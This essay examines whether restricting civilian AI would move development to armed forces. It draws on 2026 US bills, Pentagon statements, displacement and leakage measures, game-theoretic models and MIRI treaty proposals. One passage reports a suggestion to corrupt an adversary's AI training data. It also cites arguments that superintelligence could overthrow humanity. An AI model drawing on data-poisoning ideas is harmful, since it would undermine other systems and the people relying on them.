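# Military demand as a driver of technology, and whether restricting civilian AI would move its development to defence

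## The question and the terms it needs

Governments have several times judged a technology vital to war and paid to get it sooner. Nuclear fission, radar, electronic computers and microchips all received early military money, though historians disagree about how much that money mattered. This history is now used in arguments about artificial intelligence. If a state restricts what private companies may do with AI, the work might stop, slow down, or move to the armed forces and to laboratories that outsiders cannot see. In that last case, the restriction would change who develops the technology and hold it back less than its sponsors hoped.

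On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity. The bill would also pause work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time, until a new federal department had issued safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The same day, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Cameron Stanley, a senior AI official at the Pentagon, rejected any slowdown and called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. He said the Pentagon was moving ahead and that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, its platform for frontier models.

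The day before, President Trump had described even higher stakes, saying at the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A head of government who believes that has a motive to pay for the technology whatever happens to the companies that now make it. It is less clear whether he could keep paying for it under the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, states that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy such systems, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who try. The summary does not mention the armed forces.

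### How a state can drive a technology

The most familiar way is research funding, in which the state pays scientists and engineers for work whose result nobody can guarantee. Procurement, the government purchase of finished products, works differently because a firm that expects a large order has a reason to spend its own money on development beforehand. States can also give a project priority for labour and materials, so that suppliers must serve it before other customers. This may matter more than cash when steel, skilled machinists or advanced chips are scarce. And a state can impose secrecy, which keeps results from rivals but also from most of the people who could check or improve them.

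A crash programme combines several of these. It is a project in which a state accepts high costs and duplicated effort to get a technology sooner. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is an example. To save time, the managers of a crash programme may pursue several routes at once, knowing that most will prove useless. Its budget is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge it produces per unit of money.

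State money also affects work it does not pay for. Economists use the term "spillover" for a benefit that research paid for by one user brings to others. Public research spending "crowds in" private research spending if it leads companies to spend more, and "crowds out" private spending if it displaces it, for instance when public projects hire engineers whom companies would otherwise have employed. If restrictions shrank civilian AI work, armed forces that rely on its spillovers would lose some of those benefits, but armed forces that compete with companies for the same engineers might find them easier to hire.

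Spillovers happen most easily in dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. AI is an extreme case, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), because the gap between its civilian and military applications is unusually small and others can easily adapt civilian advances for military use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how a state might gather the most advanced AI work into one programme, reports that AI development is currently in the private sector, with very little government oversight. The US government may seek more control as it becomes aware of the security implications, and the extent and mechanism of that control could vary. A transfer to the military could therefore leave the same staff working in the same building for a different customer.

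### What a restriction can cover

The most important distinction here is whom a rule binds. A civilian-only restriction limits private or civilian work on a technology but not military work, while a general restriction binds the armed forces as well. Legislators often create civilian-only restrictions by adding a defence exemption, a clause that excludes military or national-security work from a law. A law without such a clause can still fail to bind the armed forces if inspectors have no access to military sites or no authority over them.

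Restrictions also differ in which activity they limit. Some limit publication but still allow the research. Export restrictions limit where goods, designs or knowledge may go, and funding restrictions withdraw public money without forbidding anything. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* argues that a government that sees how easily an army can use civilian AI has an incentive to over-regulate it, through publication blackouts and travel restrictions on researchers. Export controls on AI hardware already exist. A state can therefore restrict a technology because it is dangerous to the public or because it is useful to an enemy, and in the second case it has a strong reason to continue its own military work.

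Another group of rules limits the inputs to AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed safety and labour laws. It would cover sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts with certain dense power or liquid-cooling equipment. It would prohibit the export of chips and computers for AI use to countries without comparable laws. The text mentions no armed forces and contains no defence exemption, so it appears to be a general restriction. But existing data centres could keep running, and a defence ministry could rent or requisition capacity in them without breaking the rule against construction or putting up a new building that would reveal the shift to military use.

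### Where the work can go

A restriction may halt a technology, meaning that work on it ends, or delay it, meaning that it arrives later than it otherwise would. Both have happened, for a wide range of reasons. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists radiological "death dust" weapons among the halts, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned them. His example of a delay is the mechanised sawmill, which the English avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it.

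Redirection is effort that moves to another user, place or technology because of a restriction. This report is mainly about movement to the military, but work can also go abroad, and much of the American argument in 2026 concerned that possibility. Opponents of a slowdown said in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that Chinese companies would speed past American ones, and other sceptics thought a pause could work only with China's cooperation. By the end of November Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and a prominent advocate of slower development, was calling an outright pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that the United States should pause as soon as possible and then try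 very hard to reach an international agreement. If those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Both take the risk of work moving abroad seriously, but they differ over whether diplomacy can contain it.

The work can also continue in secret, with the same people no longer publishing or declaring what they do. Or it can shift to a substitute technology. According to Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, when the American defence research agency DARPA ended its ten-year programme on "machines that think" in the early 1990s, it put the money into applied computing such as the modelling of nuclear explosions. No law required that decision, but a legal restriction could redirect money in a similar way. The destinations overlap, since a company might move abroad and secretly work for a foreign army.

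### Redirection and persistence

Suppose a state restricts civilian AI, and a year later its armed forces have a large AI programme. The restriction may have caused the programme. The programme may equally be a case of persistence, meaning military work that continues after a restriction but that the armed forces would have done anyway. An outside observer would see the same thing in either case.

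American statements about AI give little help in separating them. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. Two months later John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave his answer to the idea of a six-month pause, as Demarest reported in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023): "No." That is evidence of an intention to persist. It tells us nothing about whether the Pentagon would have done more had the companies stopped. The figures for GenAI.mil carry a similar warning. Before the platform's launch, Stanley said, perhaps 80,000 people across the department used AI, against the 2 million a week he reported in September 2026. Had Congress imposed a pause on civilian development in between, a simple comparison of before and after would have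 credited the pause with the whole of this growth. (The figures count users, moreover, and say little about how much AI the department develops.)

Criminologists have faced the same problem for decades, because critics of police operations often claim that they only move crime elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* describes one such claim from Newport News, Virginia. After police closed a street-corner marijuana market, observers thought the trade had moved to another drug market. A closer look showed that they had mistaken persistence for displacement, since the other market sold heroin, was much smaller, and included none of the former marijuana dealers.

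Distinguishing the two requires an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction, known as a counterfactual or baseline. This estimate is also needed to calculate the redirected share, which is the rise in military effort caused by a restriction divided by the fall in civilian effort it causes. Each quantity is a difference between the world with the restriction and the world without it. A difference between this year and last year can be used instead only if effort would otherwise have stayed level.

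Suppose that, without any restriction, civilian effort on some technology would stay at 100 units and military effort at 10. A civilian-only restriction then cuts civilian effort to 20, and military effort rises to 30. Civilian effort has fallen by 80 units and military effort has risen by 20, so the redirected share is 20/80, or 25%. Total effort has fallen by more than half, from 110 units to 50.

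If military effort stays at 10, the military's share of all remaining work still rises from 9% to 33%, because the civilian part has shrunk. A report that this share had more than tripled would be correct, but it would not show any redirection. The last row of the table changes only the baseline, where the armed forces already had plans to reach 25 units anyway.

| Invented case | Civilian effort | Military effort | Total | Military portion of all work | Redirected share |
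|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% | none |
| After it, military effort rises because of it | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% | 25% |
| After it, military effort does not change | 20 | 10 | 30 | 33% | 0% |
| After it, military effort would have reached 25 anyway | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% | about 6% |

The second and fourth rows show the same observable activity. Their redirected shares differ only because they are based on different assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

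The share can also fall below zero. If military effort would have grown to 38 without the restriction but reaches only 30 with it, the restriction has slowed the armed forces too, and the share is minus 10%. Criminologists call the equivalent "diffusion of benefits", which occurs when crime also falls near the policed area. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 studies and, according to a summary by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, found displacement in 26% of the 572 checks for it and diffusion in 27%. These rates describe crimes such as burglary and drug dealing and cannot be applied to states, but they show that displacement should be measured in each case rather than assumed. The Center adds that some displacement goes undetected because offenders move to places or offences for which no data exist. That caution applies even more to classified laboratories.

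Displacement also requires that the restriction reduce civilian work. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (2003) introduced a measure of displacement that counts a rise in crime nearby as an effect of policing only if crime fell in the target area. Similarly, if companies ignore or evade a civilian-only restriction and carry on as before, a rise in military work can't come from effort the restriction drove out.

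Climate policy has a ratio of the same form. IPCC (2007), the fourth assessment by the UN's climate panel, defines "carbon leakage" as the rise in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. A later version of the definition, which IPBES's *leakage effect* reproduces, measures the reduction "relative to a baseline". Estimates of leakage depend heavily on the model used. One study of the Kyoto Protocol put it at 10.5%, with a range of 5% to 15% under different assumptions about trade, the movement of capital and other factors. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* describes a worst case in which emissions elsewhere rise by more than the acting region cuts. The equivalent for AI would be a redirected share above 100%, with more total work after the restriction than before. A strong claim that restriction backfires needs something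 like this, or an argument that military work is more dangerous per unit than civilian work.

Progress also depends on how much each unit of effort yields. Secrecy may lower that yield, since fewer people can spot errors and separate teams may repeat each other's failures. If a secret unit in the invented example produced half as much as an open one, the 20 added units would replace the output of only 10 of the 80 lost units, and the redirected share measured in results would be 12.5%. A low yield doesn't guarantee safety, because a crash programme could lower the yield further and still deliver a particular weapon early.

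### Which cases can test the claim

No country has yet stopped civilian work on frontier AI while its military continued, so the evidence has to come from other technologies and from narrower rules. Useful cases are those in which a state either paid to speed up a technology for war or restricted work on it, and which left enough records to follow civilian and military work separately. Wartime crash programmes and Cold War purchases show how much a determined state can accelerate a technology. But restrictions on civilians rarely prompted them, so they cannot by themselves show that such restrictions move development to the military. Past restrictions are closer to the question, especially those that applied to civilians but not to the military. Treaties that restricted the armed forces themselves provide a comparison.

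The first group is better known because people remember technologies that worked, such as the atomic bomb and radar. Maas argues that people remember new weapons and failed arms control but largely forget technologies that nobody built, so they underestimate how often states have held back. He counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. When a state gives up a promising weapon, later observers also tend to conclude that the weapon could never have worked. A list of famous successes will therefore overstate both what military funding achieves and how certain that funding is to appear.

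Correcting for this does not make restraint easy. Maas himself thinks AI lacks several features that helped in earlier cases, such as a long development path with no profitable uses along the way. His list also cannot account for programmes that moved into secrecy and stayed there. These would be missing from the public record, and historians could easily have listed the technology as abandoned.

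## The argument that restriction moves development to the military

Critics of a pause in AI development often warn that the work would carry on somewhere worse. In one version of this warning, the worse place is the country's own armed forces. That version has five premises:

1. The state judges the technology vital to its security.
2. Its armed forces are exempt from the restriction, or exempt themselves by ignoring it or reading it narrowly.
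3. The people, money and computers that the restriction frees can move to military work.
4. Rival states do not stop.
5. The work that remains is more secret and less safe than the work that the restriction ended.

Advocates draw two conclusions from this. The weaker is that a civilian-only restriction moves some development to the military, and the stronger is that the restriction leaves the world in more danger than before. Advocates tend to treat them as one claim, although they rest on different premises.

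### Which premises the conclusions need

Restricting civilian AI can move development to the military only if the state wants the technology, the rule does not cover the armed forces, and resources can be transferred. How much moves depends largely on whether the state provides new funding. Suppose, with invented figures, that a defence ministry has $500 million a year for AI engineers and pays each $500,000, so it employs 1,000. A restriction then puts 10,000 civilian engineers out of work, and the going rate falls to $400,000. The same budget now employs 1,250. The restriction has increased military effort without any government decision to expand it, but only 250 of the 10,000 displaced engineers, or 2.5%, have moved to the military. To hire 25% of them, the ministry would need to employ 3,500 engineers in total, at a cost of $1.4 billion a year, nearly three times its old budget.

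The belief that AI is vital cannot explain such an increase by itself, because the state presumably held that belief before the restriction, when rivals were also already at work. The restriction must therefore change something else. It makes engineers cheaper to hire, but this effect is small in the example. The loss of a supplier could matter more, because an army that used to buy its models from companies may have to pay for their whole development once companies are barred from building them. Advocates seldom explain this step, which works only if the army could develop such models without a commercial industry.

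The premise about rivals is less essential to the argument than its prominence in the debate suggests. A government might want powerful AI to extend a lead or to watch its own citizens, even if no other country were close. Rivals matter mostly as a reason to believe that the state will judge the technology vital. They also support a separate argument, that a country which restricts its own AI falls behind, which would hold even if its armed forces did nothing new.

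The argument that the restriction increases danger also depends on the premise about secrecy and safety, unless the redirected share exceeds 100%. Let *r* be the redirected share, *a* the risk from each unit of civilian work and *b* the risk from each unit of military work. Ending one unit of civilian work removes a risk of *a* and adds a risk of *r* × *b*, so total risk rises only if *b*/*a* is greater than 1/*r*. If the redirected share is 25%, military work would have to be more than four times as dangerous per unit as civilian work. If it is 2.5%, military work would have to be more than forty times as dangerous.

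In this sum, each unit of work adds to the risk. If one sufficiently advanced project could cause a catastrophe, the total amount of work would matter less than how soon the leading project reached the dangerous level. A small but well-funded military programme could then be worse than the share of work redirected to it would suggest.

### Who makes the argument, and how much of it

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose gave one of the fuller accounts of where AI development might go if some countries paused it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the online debate she took part in, quotes her list of likely effects. She expected illegal laboratories to appear in the countries that paused and to use computers abroad to evade detection. The researchers least concerned with safety would join laboratories based in countries without a pause, in some cases working remotely. Governments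 of those countries would encourage AI investment in the hope of leaping ahead. Enforcement would become harder every year as hardware became cheaper and smaller.

Belrose considered a pause that some Western governments impose and other countries refuse. She thought a worldwide agreement highly unlikely, because each country could gain economically and militarily by staying out, or by signing and continuing in secret. She expected the work to move to lawbreakers and to other countries, where governments that had never accepted the pause would expand their programmes, and she expected the remaining work to be less safe. She did not include the pausing country's own armed forces among those who would take over the work.

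Her safety argument depends on who would evade the rule, because people who break a ban or move to escape it probably care less about safety than people who obey it. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to comply. This reasoning is plausible for illegal laboratories but harder to apply to a lawful military programme, which could hire the most careful engineers from the companies that had to stop. The danger in such a programme would have to come from haste, its intended use, or secrecy that keeps outside critics away.

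Secrecy also improves safety if it prevents theft. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told a US Senate hearing in April 2023 that others could steal and misuse technology that Americans develop for benign purposes. He opposed a pause, although he also said, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023), that some applications of large models, including cyber and biological weapons, posed "grave risks".

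A subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee held that hearing about four weeks after the open letter asking for a six-month halt. The other two witnesses were Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, and Josh Lospinoso, the chief executive of Shift5. Both companies supply military technology. Senator Mike Rounds asked for the witnesses' views on the letter, and all three answered that a pause would be neither feasible nor militarily advisable, Defense Daily reported.

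Their reasons concerned other countries. Matheny doubted that anyone could broker an international pause "that would actually be verifiable". Sankar feared that China would use a pause to set standards for the rest of the world, including its rules against AI output critical of the government. In Gizmodo Australia's account, none of them predicted that a pause would move American civilian work into the Pentagon. They also did not oppose regulation in general. MeriTalk described a consensus at the hearing that the United States should lead in setting standards for democratic regulation of AI.

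Some of the testimony counts against the premise that resources move easily. Sankar complained that his company found it easier to bring advanced AI to the insurer AIG than to the Army or the Air Force, and Lospinoso called American weapons systems "simply not AI ready". A military that struggles to adopt finished software may struggle at least as much to take in the engineers who write it. Sankar wanted the department to spend at least 5% of its budget on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries", and he had a commercial interest in such spending. That share would be about $38 billion of the $768 billion total reported by Gizmodo Australia.

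The witnesses also considered slowing rivals down. Matheny and Lospinoso suggested that the United States might corrupt the data an adversary used to train its military AI, to gain time for the Pentagon.

Pentagon officials have come closer to supporting the premise that armed forces exempt themselves from restrictions. In 2023, John Sherman rejected a six-month pause for both the Department of Defense and "the intelligence community". However, the pause was voluntary, so his refusal does not show what he would have done under a binding law. Demarest reported that Sherman also wanted companies to continue, because a halt risked ceding leadership in AI to China or Russia. The Pentagon already had at least 685 AI projects in early 2021, two years before the open letter requesting the pause, so his answer more likely meant that existing military work would continue than that civilian development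 would move to the military.

In September 2026, Cameron Stanley likened a slowdown to "unilateral disarmament", or giving up weapons while an opponent keeps its own. The comparison relies on two of the argument's premises, that AI is vital to security and that rivals will continue developing it. His other remarks suggest that he did not expect a slowdown to move the work to the military. According to MeriTalk, he praised the department's "great relationship with our frontier labs" and said it wanted to "harness" their commercial dominance for its own objectives. An official who expected to inherit the laboratories' work after a restriction would have less reason to oppose one. Stanley seems to have regarded the companies as a source of military strength that a slowdown would weaken.

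Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations at Deakin University, comes closest to making the whole argument in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026), published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He considers a demanding version of the pause, in which the few actors able to build the most capable systems agree on risk thresholds, slow down together and verify one another. He argues that even this would fail, because states increasingly associate AI with survival and military advantage, and each would have to slow down without knowing whether its rivals had. AI is also harder to inspect than a centrifuge plant, because it depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent spread across the world economy.

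Amir's main example of redirection is China's response to American controls on advanced chips. Within a year, he writes, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, and capability had "migrated rather than disappeared". This movement was between countries, after one state restricted another. Part of it may also be persistence, since China could have built up its own chip industry without the controls, and one successful chip does not show how much Chinese capability the controls prevented. Amir argues that the technology is vital, that rivals are unwilling to hold back and that restricted work migrates, but he does not argue that restricting a country's companies would enlarge its armed forces' programme. He also calls the determinism "partial", and believes states could still agree to keep humans in charge of lethal force and to open crisis channels.

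None of these advocates sets out all five premises. The numbered argument is a reconstruction from their partial arguments. What they said gives the least support to its most distinctive step, that restricting companies would lead to a larger military programme at home.

### Competition as the underlying theory

The belief that states will not hold back has a more general basis in "military–economic adaptationism", a theory the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2015. In this theory, economic and military competition constrain how technology and society develop together. A state that does not adopt a useful machine or weapon risks defeat, poverty or dependence on the states that do. It may then copy them or lose the power to keep its own social arrangements. Eventually, the technologies in general use are those that helped their users compete, even if nobody would otherwise have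 chosen them.

Dafoe's claim depends on the scale of analysis. He holds that accounts stressing human choice and those stressing the force of technology can each be right under particular conditions, of which scale is the most prominent. Competition may leave little room for choice across many states and several generations, but it is less useful for predicting what one defence ministry will do in the five years after a single law.

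Some evidence supports the competitive mechanism. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of how states adopted technology over the past two hundred years, finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when international power is less concentrated in a few states. The study's explanation is that leaders in a more competitive system do more to speed adoption because they want to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion. But most states adopt technology that someone else invented, so the finding concerns how fast countries take up existing technology and does not establish that armed forces take over development when civilians have to stop.

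Competition also creates a problem for the argument. If rivalry pushes leaders to speed up a technology, it should also make them reluctant to restrict the companies that supply it. A government that feared its rivals enough to start a large military programme would probably reject a strict civilian rule, or repeal it. The argument therefore applies best when government institutions disagree, for example when a legislature worried about public safety restricts companies but exempts defence because the defence ministry insists.

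In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) made a broader claim, the Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposed that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A neglected technology might arrive by an indirect route, or general progress might make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort would be enough. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if a capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people never developed a technology that they could have developed.

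The conjecture's condition is that scientific and technological development as a whole does not cease, so it would still be met under a ban on AI alone, even one that bound every army in the world. The conjecture would then still predict that the capability arrives eventually, but not when, or who develops it first. Bostrom allows that research funding can bring some capabilities forward, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies appear. Someone could accept all this and still favour a restriction that delayed dangerous AI by thirty years. The conjecture is a reason to doubt that AI can be prevented permanently, but it provides little evidence on whether restriction would move development to the military.

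In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers something closer to a civilian-only restriction. He imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, and that the physicist Leo Szilard had realised this in 1933. The US government might then have banned nuclear physics outside high-security government facilities. Bostrom expects the ban to fail. Excluded students would guess the reason, government employees would let information slip, spies would carry the secret abroad, and scientists in other countries would make the discovery themselves. The ban fails because the secret gets out, so the example does not directly support the claim that government laboratories would expand. It also gives reason to doubt that the remaining work would stay secret. Real bombs needed kilograms of fissile material that was hard to produce, which made them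 far easier to control than the imagined kind.

The actual history suggests another way that fear of a technology can lead to military work on it. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, and after further prompting from the British, the government launched the Manhattan Project. A government warned that a technology is dangerous can conclude that it is also powerful. Campaigners for AI restrictions might similarly increase military interest in AI, even if their proposed law never passed.

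### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, a civilian-only restriction on a technology should cause military effort on it to rise. The cause of a rise can be hard to identify, because alarm about the technology could lead a legislature to restrict companies and a defence ministry to start a programme in the same year, without either decision causing the other.

Some evidence would help to separate the two explanations. If the restriction caused the increase, the increase should come after the restriction took effect, or at least after people expected it, and should be largest in the activities it covered. Payrolls and contracts should show engineers and computers moving from restricted companies to defence projects. Ministries might cite the loss of commercial suppliers to justify new budgets. The increase should be smaller in a similar country that faced the same rivals but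 did not restrict its companies. A general restriction that binds the armed forces, and that inspectors can enforce, should cause little or no increase.

Military work that continued after the civilian restriction would not meet this test, nor would military work that grew in response to a rival's progress. Dafoe's theory of competition could still be correct in either case, but the restriction would have caused none of the military work.

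## The argument that restriction slows military work too, or can be made to

One reply to the redirection argument is that restricting commercial AI companies could slow the armed forces too, if they depend on those companies. Cameron Stanley's praise for the companies in September 2026 suggested that they do. Another reply is that the outcome depends on whom the restriction covers, whether anyone can check compliance, and how vital the state believes the technology to be.

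### Armed forces as customers

Armies need explosives, steel, computers and the internet, and private firms produce most of them. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* uses these examples to argue that a government can rely on a technology for its military power and remain "a mere customer", often not even the largest. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but the US government can leave most of the production chain open and keep only the last few steps secret. The essay predicts that armed forces will become important buyers of AI and build some of their own tools, without taking over chip factories, data centres or research.

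The essay opposes the idea that governments must nationalise AI. Its reasoning implies that restricting civilian AI would leave the military short of the technology but also give it a reason to develop its own. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the supply chain the military would have to rebuild.

Civilian markets also make technology cheaper. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on three case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger, describes how this process broke down in nuclear power. At first, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by the same fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and discouraged small design experiments, so the industry was slower to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely.

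Ending civilian sales of a dual-use machine could slow the fall in its cost, even for an army exempt from the ban. Suppose manufacturers have built 100 units, civilians buy 90 more each year and the army buys 10, and each doubling of the total number built cuts the unit cost by 20%. With both buyers, the unit cost falls by 20% in one year. Without civilian sales, the army must wait ten years for the same fall or buy far more machines than it wants. AI Impacts is very uncertain how far this effect applies to AI, since developers might make progress towards dangerous systems with little deployment.

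### Grace and the technologies that nobody pursued

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, also of AI Impacts, disputed the belief that valuable technology is bound to arrive. She wrote for people who feared AI but dismissed the idea of slowing it. She defined slowing as slower progress overall, a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, or a halt to some kinds of work until developers could show that the work was safe.

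Her main evidence is a list of technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value and that safety or ethical concerns had held back. It includes nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concluded that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces opposing those choices are "feebler than commonly thought".

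Grace also criticised the habit of treating any force above zero as unlimited, which makes a regulation seem worthless unless it stops every dangerous project. Some people who argue for redirection make this mistake when they show that some work could move to the military and then assume that all of it would. Her point that clumsy rules also slow things down supports the dependence view more directly, since a badly aimed law on companies may obstruct their military contracts too.

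The list is weaker evidence about armies than about companies, because for most of its entries no defence ministry was ready to take over development. Grace includes nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, but adds that these may not be useful. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a later catalogue of such cases, lists weapons only among the "plausible" ones that the group had not investigated. The three it had investigated were geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

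AI Impacts considers the wide spread of the potential benefits the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. For example, more nuclear plants would have improved public health, but no single decision-maker could have collected all the benefits. A state that acquires a better weapon keeps the advantage for itself, so the temptation should be stronger in military cases. AI Impacts also accepts that governments will do things most people consider unethical if they expect to keep them secret, and gives Soviet research on biological weapons as its best example.

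One of Grace's cases is genetic modification of humans, which might make a country more competitive with its rivals. Many countries barely pursue it, though they have no explicit agreement to hold back. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. But any advantage from such work would take a generation to appear, whereas a government might expect one from AI within a few years.

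### When racing pays

Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race. In her simplest game, two players each have ten units of wealth, and building the technology costs one unit. If only one player builds it, that player takes the other's ten. She then adds a chance that the technology, if either player builds it, destroys everything both players have. The table gives one player's expected payoff for three values of that chance.

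| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Neither builds | Builds alone | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

Building is always the better choice if the chance of destruction is 0%, and never if it is 100%. At 50%, each player does best to copy the other, so both can refrain if each trusts the other to do so. With these payoffs, a player gains from building alone only if the chance of destruction is below 45%. Above 90%, it should refrain even when its rival builds. Grace stresses that the figures are made up and that real costs and losses would change the thresholds.

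She also built a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and each gets half the benefit of the other's safety work. In one version, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the opponent puts all its effort into speed. The best response is still to put everything into safety, because the opponent is likely to win and this makes its AI safer. This result depends on sharing safety research, so a secret military programme that neither published its own nor used anyone else's would weaken the reason for restraint.

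The players in these games are countries or laboratories. Grace does not separate a country's armed forces from its companies, so she does not address a military exemption. Her game can still represent one. Legislators who put the chance of destruction at 60% will want to forbid the technology, while a defence ministry that puts it at 5% will want to build it. Grace guessed that some efforts to slow AI would be good, but said she could go either way.

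### What states have given up

The list in Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog essay adds more weapons and more decisions by governments about their own programmes to the cases already described. It supports the view that the result of a restriction depends on its design and on what the state believes.

| Technology | What happened | Maas's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exotic nuclear delivery systems and space-based missile defences | The United States did not pursue many proposals | Concern about risk, and treaty commitments |
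| Weather control in the Vietnam era | Programmes ended | Treaties |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Development ended | Concern about risk, and cost |
| India's nuclear weapons and early Soviet long-range missiles | Both programmes suffered delays | Political or bureaucratic infighting |
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | A ban lasted 250 years | Government policy |
| OGAS, an early Soviet "internet" | A committee ended the project | None given |

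These cases count against the idea that a state always acquires every weapon it can, but they do not show that legal restrictions on civilians slow military work, because in most of the military cases the government was restraining itself.

Some of these technologies may have failed anyway. Maas concedes that decision-makers sometimes thought a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. But he argues that politics decided other cases, and that a few decisions seem to have reflected real concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure. Some of his explanations are open to doubt. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the limited range of batteries is at least as plausible a cause.

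The objection is strongest for AI, which armed forces already use every day. Abandoning nuclear aircraft because of their cost does not show that a government would give up a system that works. But the same cases offer some support to the dependence view, because if cost can make an army abandon a weapon, a civilian restriction that raises the army's costs might do so too.

Maas sees three obstacles to restraint: AI earns profits as it develops, no single institution controls its development, and public aversion is weaker than it was for some earlier technologies. He suggests that lawyers could influence how policymakers perceive AI, change the interests of competing institutions, or steer investment in hardware. Early choices of this kind can have lasting effects. For example, a preference for other approaches may have delayed neural networks, the basis of current AI, by decades. The measures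 Maas suggests would work mainly by changing how much a state wants the technology, before any inspector has to enforce a ban.

### A ban that binds armies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have a simpler reason to reject a defence exemption. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the book's website, says they want treaties that stop governments as well as corporations from building it. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) had already called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries".

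The website's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* does this by having each state promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. An army is part of the state that signs, so the draft binds it without naming it. An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, explicitly prohibits "civilian or military development" of dangerous AI.

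This position accepts much of the redirection argument. It assumes that armed forces could continue under a rule that bound only companies, and that some states would continue if only cautious ones stopped. In MIRI's full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. They also warn of covert state-backed projects in countries that have joined the agreement. They write that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but might appear as governments recognised what was at stake.

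Yudkowsky and Soares's case for restricting both companies and militaries does not depend on whether restricting companies enlarges military programmes. If superintelligence kills everyone, military work that would have gone on anyway is just as dangerous as work that moved from companies to the military.

Yudkowsky and Soares differ from the redirection argument on what states want. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they call AI development "a race to suicide" and argue that leaders who understood this would help to enforce a treaty. They concede that a state might take the gamble if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In Grace's game, too, a player who builds alone at a 5% risk expects to gain eight units. The treaty's stability therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe. According to Lawfare's review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares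 have not settled how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, or what would happen before the first superhuman system. A leader who doubts them on any of these points may still expect to gain from building it. In that case, they would have the other powers threaten force, and use it if necessary.
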